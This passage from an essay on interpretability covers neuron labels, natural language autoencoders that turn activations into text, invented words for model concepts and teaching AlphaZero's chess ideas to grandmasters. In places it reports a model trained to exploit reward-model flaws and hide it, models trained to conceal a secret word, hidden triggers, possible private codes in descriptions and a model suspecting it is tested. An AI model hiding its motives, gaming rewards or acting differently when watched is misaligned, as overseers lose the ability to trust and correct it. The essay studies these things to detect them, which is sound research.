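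Stated reasons can also predict a model's other answers without having produced the original one, as the swapped explanations showed. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tests more directly whether the written reasoning contributed to an answer. It separates two routes from the question to the answer, one through the reasoning and one that skips it, by blocking the model's access to the question or to the reasoning while it answers. If the model gives the same answer without access to its reasoning, the reasoning may have been unnecessary, even if it looks sensible and predicts other answers well.

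Hint tests work only when the hint influences the model's answer. Mayne and colleagues say this is becoming less common, which leaves fewer cases to examine. Their own test avoids this problem, but it measures the average case, and they accept that this may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

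## Can a model's internal states be put into human language?

All four views assume that people can state what a model computes in terms they already have. A faithful account, an answer to a question and a test of understanding all require words, rules or pictures, but there may be none that fit some of what happens inside a large network.

In 2019, Holzinger and colleagues distinguished data that people understand directly from data that they don't. The first group includes text, images and anything people can draw in up to three dimensions. The second includes spaces with more dimensions and inputs in unknown symbols, such as Chinese text for someone who reads only English. Activations belong to the second group. For a single chess position, one layer of AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, produces 16,384 numbers, which together represent a point in a space of 16,384 dimensions.

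Holzinger and colleagues cite no experiment showing that the limit is three, and their claim depends heavily on the word "directly". People who can't picture eight dimensions can still read a table with eight columns, and the English reader can learn Chinese or hire a translator. The practical questions are whether anyone can translate activations, and how to check a translation when nobody can read the original.

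### Labels for single neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, started with the smallest parts. They worked at OpenAI and used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2:

1. GPT-4 received passages of text with the neuron's activation at each word, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to.
2. Given only that description, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activation at each word of a passage.
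3. The researchers compared the predictions with the real activations. The score was roughly the correlation between the two, so 1 meant a perfect match and 0 meant that the label was no help.

More than 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, the vast majority of labels scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse labels than people. Scores improved when GPT-4 revised its labels after considering possible counterexamples, but the labeling method worked less well on larger models.

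A score may be low because the neuron responds to many unrelated things, because GPT-4 missed the pattern, or because the neuron stands for a concept that people have no word for. OpenAI's summary mentions the last possibility, but the score doesn't show which cause is responsible.

High scores are also hard to interpret. Suppose a neuron responds to every day of the week but the test passages mention only Mondays. The label "the word Monday" would score perfectly on those passages but fail on one about Tuesday. A label also doesn't describe how the neuron affects the rest of the network. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that responds to full stops might signal that a capital letter comes next, or it might count sentences.

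*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two stricter tests to the labels. The first was whether a neuron responded to all text that referred to the labelled concept and to no other text. The second was whether the neuron had a causal role in how the model handled the concept. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little causal effect.

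### Translating a whole activation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) presents a method for describing a whole activation at once. The method uses two modified copies of the model being explained. The "verbalizer" turns an activation into text, and the "reconstructor" turns the text back into an activation.

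1. The original model processes a passage, and the researchers record its activation at one word, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. They insert the activation into a fixed prompt for the verbalizer, in the place where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbalizer writes four or five short snippets describing it.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the chosen one, processes the snippets and outputs its estimate of the activation.
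4. The training program measures the error. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce that error, and it makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kinds of description that led to good estimates.

If h is the original activation, z is the text and R(z) is the rebuilt activation, both models train to reduce the same quantity:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The double bars mean distance, so the loss is the average squared distance between the original and the copy. To make it easier to interpret, the researchers convert it into the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

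FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

Here m is the average activation, and the denominator is the error from ignoring the text and always guessing m. If that guess has an average error of 0.5 and the reconstructor has an average error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

Before this training, both models get a "warm start". Claude Opus 4.5 reads many passages and writes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. After the warm start, the FVE is about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

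The descriptions are under 500 tokens long, and the FVE was still rising slowly as training continued, so the missing 20% to 40% doesn't measure what English can't express. Still, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that some information may be impossible to verbalize. For example, a model might be unable to describe a hidden trigger for its bad behaviour even though other methods could detect the trigger.

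### Why the text stays readable

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The verbalizer could write "blue blue seven" for one activation and "seven blue blue" for another, and the loss would still be low if the reconstructor learned the code. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) went up.

The warm start and a penalty keep the descriptions in English. The warm start gives the verbalizer a readable style, and the penalty discourages it from drifting too far from that style, as measured by how much its next-word probabilities have changed since the warm start.

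Readable English could still contain a hidden code, for instance in the order of the snippets. To check, the researchers shuffled the snippets, paraphrased them and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. But the writing got worse as training went on, and the researchers expect that enough training would produce a private code.

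### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed it with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the model's internal state at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, already mentioned a rabbit. One way to test such a description is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

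The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between the two to the model's own activation at the line break. When they scaled up the difference enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

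Another experiment is more informative, because adding anything related to mice might make a model write "mouse". The researchers asked for an odd number but included a note that even numbers would be rewarded, and the model almost always gave an even one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and made the same kind of adjustment, odd answers became much more common, although the edit didn't name any number. However, the setup was fragile, and they could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

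### Hidden motives and invented details

Descriptions of activations can also help people find out what is wrong with a model. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. This gave it odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. AI agents investigated the model and succeeded if they found the motive behind these habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with descriptions of the model's activations, but no access to its training data, succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without the descriptions succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

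This is a clear improvement, though the agents still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The result is also weaker evidence about the activations than it seems. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already learned about the flaws from the same training. It may have drawn the idea from that training rather than from the activations. This is a problem for someone who wants to know what a particular activation contains, but not for an investigator who only wants the right answer.

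The descriptions also contain false claims. In the couplet experiment, one included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even though the FVE rose.

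A true description of a model's internal state may reveal little if it only repeats what the passage was about. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested earlier methods of this kind by giving the describing model the original text without the activation. On some tasks, the describing model did just as well as it did with the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably score highly on their main evaluations too, and they use those evaluations only to compare versions of their own tool.

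### Pointing to a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training rewards descriptions for identifying an activation when it should reward them for explaining it. A description can be enough to rebuild an activation without containing anything true about what the activation does.

Their example is a description with two parts: that the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second part would not change the score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation.

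An experiment by other researchers supports this. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a version of the tool, built for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, that was given only implausible statements in its warm start. After training, this version rebuilt activations nearly as well as the normal one, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Much of the plausibility of Anthropic's descriptions therefore probably comes from the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start.

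Chalnev independently developed a similar method. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as confirmation that the cycle worked, "not that the descriptions are good".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other methods as well as the score. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found faulty examples with questions translated into English but answers left in the original language. When the model ignored the output of a rigged calculator, the descriptions suggested that it was using an answer it had worked out earlier, and a separate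 trace of its features supported this.

Šekrst and Geld accept these checks but point out that they are hardest to carry out where they matter most. For example, Anthropic reports that descriptions showed signs of Claude suspecting a test on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Three checks supported this measure. It was higher on tests than in real use, it fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the tests more realistic, and it moved as expected when they pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test. But a state that merely responded to artificial-looking prompts would probably pass all three checks, and nobody can look up what the model "really believed" to settle the matter.

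I think the objection is right about the score but only partly right about the tool. The experiment with rewards and penalties tested what a state does, much as swapping Texas for California did in the question about Dallas. Šekrst and Geld grant that the state influenced the model's choice and object only to calling it a belief. For many purposes, that influence is what people need to know about. The two sides largely agree that the remedy is to test individual claims by changing the model. Šekrst and Geld add that a description should separate what the score supports from what nobody has checked.

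Researchers are already moving towards checks of this kind. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately and compares the original reconstructor with an independent one, which should not be able to decode any private code. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tests models that had been trained to conceal a secret word. It puts into words the difference between each model's activations and those of its original version, and recovers the secret word for most of the models. The researchers already knew the word, so they could tell a correct description from a fluent guess. But a secret word is easy to express in English, and some of what a model has learned may not be.

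### New words for machine concepts

A model could have a concept that no English word fits. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent words for such concepts, as they do for their own. Their premise is that people and machines have different concepts. Even when a neuron seems to track something familiar, such as whether a review is positive, the match is unlikely to be exact. A new name would remind people to look for the differences, which the name "sentiment neuron" encourages them to overlook.

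Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long enough description in ordinary words might do the same job as a new word, but ask readers to imagine talking about houses without the word "house". Their example shows that existing words may be inconvenient, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Inconvenience matters if people need to use a concept often, but in the alien experiments described earlier, unfamiliar names slowed readers down at first.

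Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen as models improve, because a system that outperforms people must be doing something people don't yet know how to do. This is their answer to another objection, that the gap will close by itself.

To show how a new word could work, researchers added one to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small Google model. They trained only the numbers that represent the word, using pairs of answers in which one fitted the intended meaning and the other didn't.

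- **Length:** Gemma never met the requested length when they asked for 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. With a new word in place of "ensure" in the request, it met the limits much more often.
- **Diversity:** Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within 10 tries 69% of the time, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69. Gemma preferred 5 and 7 so strongly that it had only about a 20% chance even after 100 tries. A new word meaning roughly "different from before" greatly improved this.

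Both words convey a human idea to the model, whereas a third word captured Gemma's own idea of a good answer. When the researchers used this word to ask for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one, and when they asked for an "extremely not good" one, it refused to give a recipe at all. Gemma gave its answers to the two kinds of request average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, respectively. The researchers learned that Gemma rates refusals very low, a finding they could state in plain English.

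Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues later tested whether a model can explain such words in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They trained words for seven simple ideas, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. On average, using the new word moved Gemma's behaviour 92% of the way from its normal answers to the training examples. They then asked Gemma what each word meant and put the reply in the prompt instead of the word. Long descriptions, which a stronger model had summarised from Gemma's replies, moved its behaviour 83% of the way, while the most common one-word synonym moved it only 25%.

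Some of the synonyms make no sense to people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies from 37 sentences to 4. A reader who took "lack" in its usual English sense would misunderstand its effect, so a description can pass a test on models without informing people.

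The most difficult idea in the paper, for which people have no everyday word, was an answer to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to the usual answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when given a trained word and 28% after seeing a few examples. None of these experiments tested whether a person could learn the idea.

### Lessons from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero became stronger than any person by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be read from its network, although it had trained on no human games. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

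They chose positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. A concept was a direction v in the network's activations that separated the two:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the better and worse lines, and multiplying each by v gives the concept's strength in that line. The inequality can be reversed if a plan aims to avoid something. Of the directions that satisfied the inequality, they chose the one with the smallest total size, which tends to involve few of the network's units.

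Most of these directions were not useful, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if that version then chose AlphaZero's move more often in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could account for them just as well as activations from AlphaZero's games could.

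Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They next studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and its calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

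| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four grandmasters improved, from 13 correct answers in total to 24. This is encouraging because players this strong had little left to learn from people. But Schut and colleagues had no control group of grandmasters who studied random positions, though they had used that comparison for the student network. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from easier puzzles in the last round, or from a better sense of AlphaZero's general style.

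The researchers taught with examples rather than words, but the grandmasters' comments suggest that the ideas could be put into words afterwards. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance and then retreated it to the same square. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster explained in ordinary chess terms that the advanced pawn "serves as a hook" for White's attack. The same player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying and two of four afterwards. The new part seems to have been when to use a familiar idea, and several of AlphaZero's plans broke rules of thumb that human players rely on.

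Another concept, playing for space while behind in material, did not transfer. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected its move in one of the last. Schut and colleagues say the concept may be inherently difficult or need more examples.

### What would show that a concept can't be taught

That failure is far too little evidence that people can't understand a concept, since the grandmaster had seen only four examples and had limited time. To make a convincing case, researchers would first have to show that the concept is real by changing it inside the model and predicting the effect on its moves. They would also have to show that a student network can learn the concept from the same examples, since otherwise the examples may be inadequate.

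Experts would then need long practice with several kinds of teaching, including examples, written descriptions, and trying moves to see AlphaZero's replies. The concept would look unteachable if they did no better on new positions than experts who had practised on random positions, and more practice made no difference. The experts being taught the concept would also need to learn other concepts by the same methods, to show that the teaching works. Even then, the result would apply only to those people and methods, and a better teacher might succeed.

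The experts should also get a second attempt, with unlimited time and a board where they can move the pieces. A player who succeeds only then has grasped the idea but can't calculate fast enough to use it in a game. Schut and colleagues similarly note that people can't acquire AlphaZero's computing power but can sometimes learn the ideas it finds with that power.

A concept could also be teachable but impossible to put into words, which is more or less true of riding a bicycle. To test for that, a grandmaster who had learned a concept from examples could write a description of it, using new words if necessary, for players who had never seen the examples. If those players improved as much as others who had studied the examples, the description would have put the concept into human language. The concept would not have been put into words if the grandmaster kept succeeding while every reader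 of every description failed.
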